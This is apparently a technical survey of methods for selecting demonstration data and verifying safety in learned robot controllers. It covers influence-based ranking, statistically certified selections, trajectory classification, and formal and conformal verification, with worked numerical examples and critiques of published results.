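In simulation, the robot had to place a can in a bin. The training data contained 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories, and the validation set contained ten successes. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded in 99.2 per cent of runs, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best competing method. In a test on a real robot that had to grasp a banana, the training data contained 60 successful and 40 failed attempts, and the corresponding success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 per cent.

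These two tests mostly measure how well QoQ detects failed demonstrations. Engineers who record which demonstrations fail can delete them without computing a score. In the simulated test, the researchers also removed the reaching motion from QoQ's validation data because successful and failed trajectories share it. They kept it for the rival methods, which perform poorly without it. A third test is more informative because its training data had no explicit failures. QoQ chose the 40 most useful trajectories for moving a banana from 80 that involved four other objects, and the resulting policy succeeded in 93.3 per cent of runs.

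QoQ's main practical advantage over CUPID is that it doesn't need evaluation runs, though it can use them. In a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times and got five successes and 15 failures. They scored the training data against both groups, weighted each score by the size of its group and subtracted the failure score from the success score. The policy trained on the best 100 of 150 trajectories succeeded more often than the one trained on all 150.

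They did not test CUPID itself. They tested averaging over the validation steps, which they consider equivalent to CUPID when all runs succeed, although CUPID also uses the Hessian. In the banana-grasping task, averaging gave worse results than taking the maximum.

Taking the maximum is risky if the aim is safety, because a training step that matches one validation step and conflicts with all the others still gets a high score. Averaging over a trajectory can also hide a brief danger. If 199 steps score 0.5 and one dangerous step scores −1, the average falls only from 0.5 to 0.4925.

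### Replacing the return with a safety cost

In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates damage to objects, a policy for wiping a countertop completed the task in every run, but only 35 per cent of the runs were safe. CUPID would give all these runs a return of 1, so its scores could not distinguish the safe runs from the unsafe ones.

The derivation works for any return that engineers can compute from a recorded run. Replacing R with −C, the negative of a run's total cost, gives

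Ψ_safe(ξ) = −E[(C(τ)/T) · ΣΣ I(s′, a′; s, a)]

A positive score now means the demonstration lowers the expected cost. The action influences do not change, so engineers can compute both rankings from the same evaluation runs. To target a cost budget, they can replace C with 1 for runs over budget and 0 for the others. The score then estimates the demonstration's effect on the probability of exceeding the budget.

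No published study appears to have tested this ranking, but the closest work uses safety labels in other ways. One of the training sets in *OopsieVerse* excludes every demonstration in which an object's health score falls below 95. In a shelving task, the policy trained on this set mostly placed a cereal box in an area without fragile objects. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) instead keeps collision data and uses it in offline reinforcement learning. The resulting robot collided less often than one trained by behaviour cloning or one trained by offline reinforcement learning on successful data alone. Collision data can therefore be worth keeping if the training method teaches the robot to avoid collisions, but behaviour cloning would teach it to copy them.

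A small example shows how the two rankings can disagree. A robot carries a tray along either a short route past a glass shelf or a longer route. On the short route, it arrives on time in 90 per cent of runs and touches the shelf in 20 per cent. On the long route, it arrives on time in 60 per cent and never touches the shelf. Four of the ten demonstrations use the short route, and none of the four touches the shelf. The cloned policy therefore takes the short route with probability p = 0.4, so it arrives on time in 72 per cent of runs and touches the shelf in 8 per cent.

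An engineer now considers adding another contact-free demonstration of the short route. For this policy, p rises at the rate 1 − p = 0.6 as the demonstration's weight increases. The average return is 0.8 on the short route and 0.2 on the long one, so the success score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a cost of 1 for contact, the safety score is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12. Divided by n = 10, the scores predict that success will rise by 1.8 percentage points and contact by 1.2. Retraining on all 11 demonstrations raises success by 1.6 points and contact by 1.1.

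CUPID would add the demonstration, but the safety ranking would reject it. A filter that checks only for damage during the demonstration would keep it, because the demonstrator never touched the shelf. The influence score is worth testing because it can connect the trained policy's later contact with the shelf to a demonstration that looks harmless.

Engineers can also combine the two targets by using R − λC as the return. The demonstration's score is then 0.36 − 0.12λ, which is negative if λ is above 3. The return is 2 higher for a success than for a failure, so engineers would reject the demonstration only if they considered one contact worse than one and a half failed tasks. Alternatively, they can exclude every demonstration with a negative safety score and rank the rest by success.

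### Too few collisions to rank by

In simulation, CUPID's ranking stabilised after 25 to 50 runs on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport. Agia and colleagues argue that so few runs can be enough because filtering needs only the right order, not exact scores. That argument is weaker for a safety cost, because only runs that incur a cost contribute to the score. If 2 per cent of runs end in a collision, there is a 60 per cent chance that 25 runs include none, and every demonstration then gets a safety score of zero. If only one run ends in a collision, the ranking depends entirely on that run.

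In the tray example, 25 runs contain two contacts on average. Engineers would need about 1,150 runs to reduce the standard error of the safety score to a tenth of the score itself, or about 4,900 if contact occurred in only 2 per cent of runs.

Recording safe runs as 1 and runs with contact as −1 would give a score even if no run made contact, but that score could be misleading. Suppose 12 of 25 runs happen to take the short route and none touches the shelf. The new demonstration then scores 0.2 and appears to improve safety, although its true score on this scale is −0.24.

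A graded penalty, such as one that rises as the robot gets closer to the shelf, would provide information from every run. It would also change what the ranking measures, because a policy that keeps a greater average distance may still collide. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) notes that performance-aware methods need a training run or policy runs before they can score demonstrations. For a safety ranking, some policy runs have to be unsafe, so engineers need a simulator or a set-up in which contact does little harm.

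### Demonstrations that affect each other

CUPID adds up the scores of individual demonstrations, which assumes that each has the same effect regardless of what else is in the dataset. In the tray example, each demonstration of the long route has a success score of −0.24, so filtering by success would remove these demonstrations first. With all six removed, the policy would always take the short route, and it would touch the shelf in 20 per cent of runs instead of 8 per cent. The sum of the scores predicts a rise to only 12.8 per cent.

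Near-duplicates can also mislead the ranking, as they do with TracIn. Agia lists these neglected interactions among CUPID's limitations.

*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for redundancy when choosing simulated demonstrations to supplement real ones. It records each demonstration's influence on each evaluation run and splits this list of values into two parts. The first part is proportional to the runs' returns and gives the same ranking as CUPID. The second is the remaining influence on each run. TUCO adds one demonstration at a time, favouring those with a high score whose second part differs from what the selected set already covers. On three real-world tasks, success rates were 65, 35 and 80 percentage points higher than with all the simulated data.

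This method does not recompute influences as the selected set grows, so it would not correct the error in the tray example. It also considers only demonstrations whose influence aligns with success, and these can include demonstrations that increase collisions.

Interactions also arise between tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, extend CUPID's scores to a model with billions of parameters that learns 50 tasks together. A single ranking would favour tasks with large gradients, so they multiply a demonstration's rank-based score for its own task by its score for the others. They also reduce the computation from 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours. On six real-robot tasks, the policy trained on two thirds of the data succeeded in 68 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 60 per cent for all the data and 50 per cent for a random two thirds. The advantage over the full dataset is only 12 successes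 and could be due to chance, but the advantage over random removal is more convincing.

### Why a good ranking does not make the policy safe

An influence score estimates how a small change in a demonstration's weight would affect the original policy's average result. Curation can remove half the demonstrations or more, and the retrained policy may then visit states that were never reached in the runs used for scoring. Even an exact estimate of the average result would not limit how bad a single run could be. CUPID's policies for the bin task still failed in 12 to 16 per cent of runs.

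Agia treats safety as future work. He proposes testing policies in rare and safety-critical situations with learned world models, which predict how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. He also suggests interpretability research to help build a safety case before deployment. For now, engineers can use the scores to propose a dataset but have to test the retrained policy on new runs. If 25 new runs contain no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

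## Selecting whole trajectories with a bound on the unsafe share

An influence ranking orders demonstrations but doesn't show how many of the ones engineers keep are unsafe. If every trajectory had a reliable cost, engineers could count the ones over budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) considers the case in which nobody can write down a trustworthy cost function, but a person can still say which of two short clips looks safer and can occasionally judge whether a whole run went over budget.

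Their method scores every trajectory, keeps those above a threshold and uses 200 yes-or-no labels to bound the share of unsafe trajectories in the selection. It then trains a policy on the selection by behaviour cloning. If the labels do not support any threshold, the method issues no certificate. A certificate here is a statistical statement about a dataset, unlike a CBF, which is a function of the robot's state.

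### Learning a safety score from comparisons

The method needs a function V(s) that is higher in safer states. A neural network learns it from pairs of clips, each 30 time steps long, with a label that records only which clip is safer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, converts the scores of clips A and B into a probability:

P(A is safer than B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

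where V_A is the sum of V over the states in clip A. Training minimises the average of the loss

−ln [1/(1 + e^(−(V₊ − V₋)))]

where V₊ is the total for the clip that the person judged safer and V₋ is the total for the other. If these totals are 2 and 0, the model gives the person's answer a probability of 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If the person had given the opposite answer, the loss would be 2.13.

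The loss depends only on the total of V over each clip. If V rises by 1 at one state of a clip and falls by 1 at another, the total stays the same, so the comparisons give little information about single states. Haroon and Fleming used 1,000 pairs per task. About 97 per cent of the recorded states appeared in none of the clips, so the network has to generalise to them.

Each trajectory's score is the average of V over the whole trajectory, and this averaging cancels much of the error. The learned values correctly order 80 to 100 per cent of held-out pairs of clips, depending on the task.

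### Auditing the threshold

A high threshold keeps few trajectories, usually the safer ones. To choose it, the method uses a general procedure that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for predictive models. They treat each candidate setting as too risky until the calibration sample provides enough evidence against that assumption. Haroon and Fleming apply this to the composition of a training set. The engineer chooses the permitted unsafe share α and the error level δ, and the procedure does the following:

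1. It fixes the scores and 12 thresholds, which keep between the top 15 and the top 70 per cent of trajectories. Only then does it draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole dataset, and a person labels each as within or over budget.
2. It starts at the highest threshold and counts the labelled trajectories above it, m, and the unsafe ones among them, k.
3. It computes the probability p of finding k or fewer unsafe trajectories if the selection were just over the permitted share. The threshold passes if p is at most δ.
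4. After a pass, it tests the next lower threshold. At the first failure it stops and returns the last threshold that passed. If the first threshold fails, it refuses to certify.

If the selection contains N trajectories, the smallest number of unsafe ones that breaks the limit is U* = ⌊αN⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The 200 labels are a random sample of the dataset, so the m labels above the threshold are a random sample of the selection. The number of unsafe trajectories among them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

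p = Σ C(U*, i)·C(N − U*, m − i)/C(N, m)

The sum runs from i = 0 to k.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 trajectories, 150 of them are above the first threshold, and 30 of the 200 labels are for trajectories in this group. With α = 25 per cent, at most 37 of the 150 may be unsafe, so U* is 38. The binomial approximation does not account for the sample being a fifth of the selection.

| Unsafe among 30 labelled | Exact p | Binomial approximation | Result at δ = 10% |
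|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.034 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.091 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.191 | Fail |

To pass, a sample of 30 can contain at most four unsafe trajectories, or 13 per cent, which is about half the limit. A selection that actually contained 22 unsafe trajectories, or 15 per cent, would be within the limit but would pass only 54 per cent of the time.

If the top 150 trajectories pass, the procedure tests the top 200, of which about 40 have labels. The test passes if six of the labeled trajectories are unsafe (p = 0.063) but fails if seven are (p = 0.136). If it fails, the procedure stops and returns the top 150, even if a later threshold would have passed.

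This strict order lets the procedure test 12 thresholds without dividing δ among them. The procedure can return a threshold whose selection breaks the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The order therefore has to be fixed in advance, but the unsafe share does not have to rise steadily as the threshold falls.

The Bonferroni correction, a common alternative, allows the thresholds to be tested in any order but requires p to be at most δ/12 at each one. In the worked case, it would allow at most two unsafe trajectories out of 30. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, this correction certified 30 per cent of random calibration samples, compared with 65 per cent for the fixed order.

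### What the certificate covers

The exact guarantee is

P(the procedure certifies a selection, and its unsafe share exceeds α) ≤ δ

The probability is over the random draw of the 200 trajectories. It applies to one run of the procedure on the recorded dataset, not to future recordings.

More than 10 per cent of the certificates can be wrong, even with a 10 per cent error level. In the worked case, a selection with 38 unsafe trajectories, one more than allowed, passes in 6.8 per cent of draws. That is within the error level, but every certificate issued for this selection is wrong.

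The share of wrong certificates therefore depends on how often good selections occur. Suppose engineers have 1,000 datasets and test only the first threshold in each. The selection contains 38 unsafe trajectories in 900 of the datasets and 15 in the other 100. About 61 of the bad selections and 85 of the good ones pass the test, so 42 per cent of the certificates are wrong.

Haroon and Fleming measured this effect by repeating the audit with 2,000 random calibration samples for each of three trained scorers. The table shows five tasks, with α at 25 per cent:

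| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a wrong certificate | Share of certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The guarantee covers the values in the third column, which stay below 10 per cent. An engineer who holds a certificate needs the value in the last column, which is at most δ divided by the certification rate. For HalfCheetah, this bound is 42 per cent, about twice the measured value.

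In practice, the engineer has only one calibration sample and must estimate the certification rate from it. The resulting bound held in all 24 test cases where at least a tenth of calibration samples led to a certificate, but in only one of the other 16. A certificate is therefore weak evidence when most calibration samples from that dataset would lead to a refusal.

On PointGoal1, the procedure would need at least 360 labels to certify a selection in 90 per cent of draws. More labels help only if some score threshold gives a selection that is at most 25 per cent unsafe. If none does, the procedure certifies a selection in at most 10 per cent of draws, however many labels it gets.

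The certificate also doesn't measure how unsafe a trajectory is. With a budget of 25, a trajectory with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 500. Haroon and Fleming tested a version that bounds the selection's average cost instead, but it certified only PointGoal1, and only in 5 to 8 per cent of draws.

### Twelve safe policies, four certified tasks

The main tests used 15 simulated tasks from Liu and colleagues' collection. Five tasks limit the speed of a moving robot and have a cost budget of 20. The other ten have a robot navigate under safety constraints and have a cost budget of 25. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was within budget, so single runs could still exceed it.

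| Data used for behaviour cloning | Safety judgements needed | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | None | 2 of 15 |
| All truly safe trajectories (BC-Safe) | One label per trajectory | 12 of 15 |
| All truly safe clips | One label per clip | 2 of 15 |
| Haroon and Fleming's selection | 1,000 comparisons and 200 labels | 12 of 15 |
| Selection by a classifier | 200 labels | 11 of 15 |

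BC-Safe, the standard baseline, clones only the trajectories within budget. It failed on the same three tasks as the new method. The new method needed budget labels for only 5 to 22 per cent of the trajectories, but it also needed the 1,000 comparisons, so it did not always use fewer judgements in total. BC-Safe often earned more reward on the navigation tasks, for instance 10.4 against 7.2 on PointGoal1.

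Only four tasks received a certificate: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. When the procedure cannot certify a selection, it returns a fallback marked as uncertified. To choose the fallback, it computes a cautious lower limit on the safe share of the whole dataset and keeps that share of the trajectories, starting with the highest scores. If 60 of the 200 labels were safe, it would keep about the top 26 per cent. Eight of the 12 tasks with safe policies received only this fallback.

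The count of four certified tasks may overstate the result, because Haroon and Fleming appear to count a task as certified if at least one of its repeated runs led to a certificate. They did this for a drone task where one run of five succeeded. Only about 11 per cent of all runs on the 15 tasks led to a certificate. When they raised the permitted unsafe share to 40 per cent, eight of the nine tasks they examined were certified.

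The main results for certified runs also include a step that the certificate does not cover. To raise the reward, the method kept only the half of the selected trajectories with the highest rewards. A certified selection of 150 trajectories may contain 37 unsafe ones, and if all 37 were in the half that was kept, 49 per cent of those 75 trajectories would be unsafe. The policies also met the budget on all four tasks without this step, so it does not explain the safe results.

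The comparisons may not be worth collecting. The classifier in the last row of the table learned to recognise unsafe behaviour from the 200 labels alone and kept only one fewer task within budget. That difference could be due to chance, because the number of tasks within budget varied between 11 and 13 across sample sizes from 50 to 400 labels.

Labels used to train the classifier can't also serve as an audit, so Haroon and Fleming used 100 labels for training and another 100 for the audit. With this split, 9 per cent of runs were certified, close to the 11 per cent for the full method. With 400 labels in total, the split version certified 24 per cent of runs. Engineers who can obtain a few hundred yes-or-no labels may therefore not need the comparisons.

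### Why weighting single transitions failed

Engineers could keep every transition (a single step with its state and action) and give the safer ones more weight, instead of selecting whole trajectories. A common weight is exp(A/β), where A estimates how much the action improves safety and β controls how much the weights differ.

Haroon and Fleming tested this on nine tasks with exact safety values from the simulator. The policies met the budget on two tasks with the true cost of each step, and on one with the true discounted future cost. On HalfCheetah, where the budget was 20, the average cost was 235 with step costs and 297 with discounted future costs, compared with 106 from cloning all the data.

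In a simple model of what can go wrong, a robot takes a series of steps, each with one safe and one risky action, and a single risky action exceeds the budget. An expert who always acts safely recorded 20 per cent of the trajectories. In the others, the operator chose the safe action with 70 per cent probability, independently at each step.

At every step, 76 per cent of the actions in the data are safe. A policy cloned from these data chooses each action independently, so it completes ten steps without a risky action in only 6 per cent of runs. The expert's trajectories were safe because every action in them was safe, and the cloned policy does not preserve this correlation between actions.

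Giving safe transitions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the frequency of safe actions to 98.4 per cent. At that rate, 85 per cent of ten-step runs would be entirely safe, but fewer than one in a million 1,000-step runs would be. If engineers instead select only the trajectories without a risky action, the cloned policy always acts safely.

The zero budget makes this model unusually strict. Over 1,000 steps, the weighted policy would take 15.5 risky actions on average, which would meet a budget of 20. The model shows that rare errors accumulate over a long run, but it does not show that weighting must fail on the benchmark tasks.

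The same weighting met the budget more often with the learned V than with exact values, succeeding on seven of the nine tasks. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to the network generalizing from a violation to nearby states. But the reward often collapsed, for example to 76 on Hopper and 15 on Swimmer, compared with 998 and 116 for the selected trajectories.

On PointGoal1, weighting with a small β gave a reward of 10.8 at a cost of 16.4. Selection gave 7.5 at a cost of 8.8, so weighting used the budget better there. On CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, no weighting met the budget.

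Cutting safe trajectories into clips did not work either. Policies trained on all truly safe clips met the budget on only two of 15 tasks. A clip can be safe only because it leaves out the danger that follows. For example, a robot speeding towards a wall is safe until the last moment, so a clip that ends before then would teach the policy to approach too fast.

### Clean data and an unsafe policy

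The Swimmer results show most clearly that limiting the unsafe share of the training data does not limit the cost of the policy trained on it. Of the selected trajectories, 14.5 per cent were unsafe, well below the permitted 25 per cent, but the cloned policy's average cost was 58.9, almost three times the budget of 20.

Haroon and Fleming describe this as a certified composition, but Swimmer is not among their four certified tasks, so the selection must have been the fallback. The example still holds because the unsafe share was below the limit, so a certificate would have been correct even though the policy was unsafe.

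The unsafe trajectories may not be the main cause of the high cost, since BC-Safe used none and still had a cost of 36.8. A larger selection with the same scores reduced the cost to 14.6, which suggests that the fallback discarded data the policy needed. The costs varied widely between repeated training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

According to the paper, this gap between data and policy appears on only one task, but its BC-Safe results suggest a wider problem. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, the training data also contained no unsafe trajectories, yet the policies had costs of 32.9 and 44.2, above the budget of 25.

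Behaviour cloning can average conflicting commands, so a policy can be unsafe even if every demonstration is safe. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy may drive straight into it. The safety label doesn't show this risk because it is assigned to each trajectory separately.

A policy can also stay within budget when much of its training data is unsafe. On CarRun, a driving task with a budget of 10, 54 per cent of all trajectories were unsafe, but a policy cloned from the whole dataset had a cost of 0.7. Over 235 pairs of selections and policies, the unsafe share explained 41 per cent of the variation in cost within tasks. The share is a useful warning sign but not a substitute for testing the policy, which Haroon and Fleming do separately with new runs.

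### Retraining another learner on the certified data

Since the certificate describes the data, engineers can use a certified selection with any learning method. Haroon and Fleming tried this with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a neural network that predicts actions from the recent history, a desired reward and a target cost. When CDT was trained on all the data and the target cost was set to the budget, it exceeded the budget on nine of the ten navigation tasks. Lowering the target cost to as little as a fifth of the budget did not help on eight of them.

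They then retrained CDT on three different certified selections for each of the four certified tasks, with three random seeds per selection. All 36 runs met the budget. For the selection that the method had actually returned, the results were:

| Task | Budget | Cost, all data | Cost, certified data | Reward, all data | Reward, certified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 5 | 1 | 2,756 | 2,048 |
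| Walker2d | 20 | 1 | 3 | 2,712 | 2,686 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 6.8 | 26.1 | 7.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.8 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 5.2 |

CDT was already safe on the first two tasks, so only CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 show that selection can make it safe. On both, its reward fell by more than 70 per cent, to slightly below that of simple behaviour cloning on the certified data. Selection kept CDT within budget but removed most of the benefit of using a more capable learner.

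These results also don't show that the certificate matters. A selection has the same effect on training with or without a certificate. Three of the 12 selections were in fact more than 25 per cent unsafe, one of them 34 per cent, and CDT stayed within budget on those too.

The limit on the unsafe share did make a difference when Haroon and Fleming loosened it to 40 per cent. CDT then met the budget on only 14 of 24 selections, while behaviour cloning met it on 22. They attribute this to how the two methods use rare trajectories. Cloning tends to average them out, but CDT favours high rewards, which unsafe trajectories often have. On PointGoal1, one of the looser selections even raised CDT's cost from 36.8 to 41.5.

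The suitable limit on the unsafe share therefore depends on the learner. On one Swimmer selection with 33 per cent unsafe trajectories, the order was reversed: CDT had a cost of 18 and cloning had a cost of 96.

### Labels from a simulator

The program computed the comparisons and the 200 labels from the simulator's cost function, and no person took part in the experiments. To imitate human error, Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30 per cent of the comparisons, and in another test they made errors more likely for clips with similar costs. The selections became less clean, but the rate of wrong certificates never exceeded 10 per cent.

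The theory predicts this, since a poor score makes certification rarer but does not affect the audit. Errors in the 200 audit labels are more serious. If a person overlooks one unsafe run in five, a selection that is 31 per cent unsafe appears to be 25 per cent unsafe. Engineers could have two people label the calibration sample independently, or lower α to allow for missed violations.

The program also used the cost function to choose clips, taking them from the quarter of trajectories with the lowest total cost and the quarter with the highest. This makes many of the comparisons easy. Engineers without a cost function could not identify these trajectories, so they would have to draw clips at random or make a rough first ranking. The experiments do not show how well the score would work with clips chosen in either way.

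### Learning from the unsafe trajectories as well

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, also judge whole trajectories, but they use the unsafe ones in training instead of discarding them. Their method, TraC, needs the total cost and reward of every trajectory. It labels the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable, and it labels all unsafe trajectories, along with the safe ones with the lowest rewards, as undesirable.

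TraC first trains a reference policy π_ref by cloning all the data. It then trains a second policy π to separate the two groups. The score of a trajectory is

ψ = Σ γᵗ α ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

where γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight, and α scales the score (neither is related to the quantities with these names above). The score is positive if the new policy makes the recorded actions more likely overall than the reference policy does. The classifier's estimate that the trajectory is desirable is 1/(1 + e^(−ψ)). With both constants at 1, a policy that makes each of ten actions 10 per cent more likely has a score of 0.95 and an estimate of 72 per cent.

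Training pushes this estimate towards 1 for desirable trajectories and towards 0 for undesirable ones, with weights that vary by trajectory. The policy learns what to copy and what to avoid. In tests on three tasks, Gong and colleagues got the best results by training on both groups. A policy trained only on undesirable trajectories earned very little reward, because it had no examples of what to do.

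The main comparison covered 38 tasks in three simulators. Gong and colleagues divided each cost by its budget, so a value below 1 is safe, and averaged the results over three budgets per task.

| Simulator | TraC: reward / cost | BC-Safe: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

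TraC earned more reward than BC-Safe in all three simulators and had a lower cost in two. It met the budget on every task in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive but not on every task in SafetyGymnasium, where its average cost was close to the limit. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Haroon and Fleming, who used a single budget for each task and counted how many tasks met it.

TraC has no statistical certificate for its training data, but none is needed when every trajectory has a correct cost, because engineers can count the unsafe trajectories directly. If costs are reliable across the whole dataset, TraC makes fuller use of those costs than a method that discards every unsafe run. The audit is useful when engineers can judge only a few hundred trajectories.

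## Verifying safety after the selection

Engineers have to check the finished controller whichever rule they use to choose the data, because a new subset or a retrained network changes the quantities in the guarantee. They first recompute the error bound for the selected data. Next, they check that the certificate condition holds throughout the operating region, and then that the motors can deliver an allowed command in time. Last, they test the whole system on cases not used to build it.

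### Recomputing the error bound

A valid error bound guarantees that, with a stated probability, the learned rate of change is close enough to the true one at every state the bound covers. The bound holds only if the limits on the noise and on the unknown function, or the kernel settings, are correct. After selecting data, engineers have to recompute σ and β, using the new kernel settings if they refit them. If the selection rule used the measured values, they also need a bound that stays valid under such selection, such as the one for bounded noise.

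New measurements can show that a bound is wrong. Suppose an interval, widened to allow for measurement noise, should miss 1 per cent of new readings but misses five out of 100. A correct interval would miss five or more only 0.3 per cent of the time. If the interval misses none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The readings must come from the states where the filter has least room for error, such as those next to the wall.

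### Proving the condition for a given model

An accurate model does not guarantee that the certificate is valid. For controllers that contain neural networks, engineers can check the certificate with α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box (a region with a lower and an upper limit for each variable). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to control. The engineer combines the model, the controller and h into one function,

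F(x) = (dh/dt under the controller) + γh

and the program tries to prove that F is positive wherever h is zero or more:

1. It searches for a counterexample by moving many trial states in the direction that lowers F. If it finds one, it returns "falsified".
2. Otherwise it encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and derives a linear lower bound on F for the whole box. If the lowest value of that bound is positive, it returns "verified".
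3. If the bound is too loose, it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the time limit passes first, it returns "unknown".

Suppose the model predicts that the robot on the track moves at 0.3 metres per second at x = 0, and that this speed falls evenly to −0.1 at the wall. With a gain of 1, F is 0.7 − 0.6x, which is positive everywhere. A crude bound combines the highest speed in a box with the lowest h. For the whole track it gives −0.3, which settles nothing. After three splits, each of the four remaining boxes has a positive bound, and the proof is complete. (The program's linear bounds are tighter and would need no split here.)

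The proof covers every state in the region, but it applies only to the model. Li and colleagues extend their stability proofs to disturbances by treating the disturbance as an extra input with its own limits, and engineers can treat the model's error the same way. On the track, F is only 0.1 at the wall, so the proof holds with an error bound of 0.05 and fails with one of 0.15. A data selection that widens the bound near the wall can therefore invalidate the proof even if the model's predictions stay the same. If the error bound holds with 95 per cent probability, the proof's conclusion also holds with 95 per cent probability.

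Retraining changes the network, so engineers have to repeat the safety proof. Li and colleagues report that putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss can make this easier. In a drone example, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Conformal reachability

Engineers who cannot justify an error bound for the dynamics can measure prediction errors over whole runs. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) do this with conformal prediction in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a neural network to predict the next state and apply it repeatedly to predict K steps ahead under a given policy. They compare its predictions with real outcomes on a calibration sample of runs, and choose an error limit for each step so that a new run stays within all the limits with probability 1 − α. These limits form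 a tube around the predicted path, and a starting state passes if its tube stays clear of the unsafe set.

Suppose the error limit on the track is 0.15 metres after ten steps. If the model predicts x = 0.8 from a given start, the tube ends at 0.95, short of the wall, and the start passes. If the model predicts 0.9, the tube extends past the wall to 1.05 and the start fails.

If a share v of N fresh starting states passes, the theorem gives

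P(a run is safe) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α)(1 − δ)

The square root allows for the limited number of starts. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 fresh starts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these settings, the bound cannot exceed 83 per cent even if every start passes.

The theorem also assumes that the coverage of 1 − α holds separately for every starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. The runs that leave their tubes could all begin at states that pass the check, in which case engineers can claim only v − α, less the allowance for sampling. For shares above about 72 per cent, this safer formula gives a higher figure than the theorem. The strongest results are therefore probably still valid, but for lower shares the published formula may give too high a guarantee.

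One version of the method divides α equally among the steps, so longer runs need more calibration data. With 1,000 calibration runs and 50 steps, each limit is the second-largest recorded error, and beyond 100 steps the sample is too small to set any limit. The other version calibrates a single score for the whole run, the largest weighted error. The two versions gave nearly the same result in most of the experiments.

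Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated settings and also used the tubes in training to make the policy safer. On a cart-pole, their policy had a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. No competing policy had a useful bound beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, two competing policies also had good bounds over long periods, but mainly because their drones hardly moved. In other tasks, some competing policies earned more reward but had much weaker safety.

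Engineers can estimate the policy's overall failure rate better by counting failures in the calibration runs than by using the tubes. If none of the 1,000 runs broke a limit, the failure rate is at most 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The tubes are useful for identifying which starting states look dangerous and which step causes the problem.

### A certificate for a system known only from samples

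Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, learn a barrier certificate for systems whose motion is partly random and for which they have no model. The certificate is a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B is at most η at every starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

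By a theorem that Kushner published in 1967, the system then avoids the unsafe set for T steps with a probability of at least

1 − (η + cT)

To check the third condition, Schön and colleagues estimate the expected value of B as a weighted sum of its values at recorded next states. They then tighten the condition in proportion to ε, a bound on the estimate's error.

The first test used 1,000 samples of a system with two state variables and a horizon of five steps. With η = 0.263 and c = 0.047, the certificate guaranteed a safety probability of 50.0 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for a simpler certificate. In 10,000 simulated runs, the estimated probability was 85 to 88 per cent. Those runs all began at one state, whereas the certificate covers every state in the starting set, so part of the gap may exist because other starting states are less safe.

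In the second test, a neural network steered a car past a slower one. Over five steps, or 2.5 seconds, the certificate gave a safety guarantee of 53.7 per cent with ε = 0, which treats the estimate from the samples as exact, but only 5.07 per cent with ε = 0.021. The guarantee is conditional on a guess when users choose ε by hand, which Schön and colleagues say they often do because theoretical values tend to be far too cautious.

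The theory also assumes independent, uniform samples from the whole state space. A dataset selected for its relevance to the wall breaks this assumption, so engineers would need a separate uniform sample for the certificate. The method approximates B and the dynamics with a limited number of waves, but Schön and colleagues leave the size of the resulting error to future work.

Waves are used because general solvers did not finish even a minimal version of the problem in reasonable time. One reason is that the number of nonlinear terms in a kernel method such as a GP grows with the square of the number of samples. Using 40 samples instead of 6,957 would cut the number of terms by a factor of about 30,000. Data selection could therefore make a formal proof more practical, provided the filter uses the same subset throughout the region.

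| | Formal verification | Conformal reachability | Barrier certificate from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every state in the region | Random starts, for K steps | Every start in a set, for T steps |
| What it relies on | A correct model or a valid error bound | Calibration runs with the same policy and conditions | Uniform samples and a valid ε |
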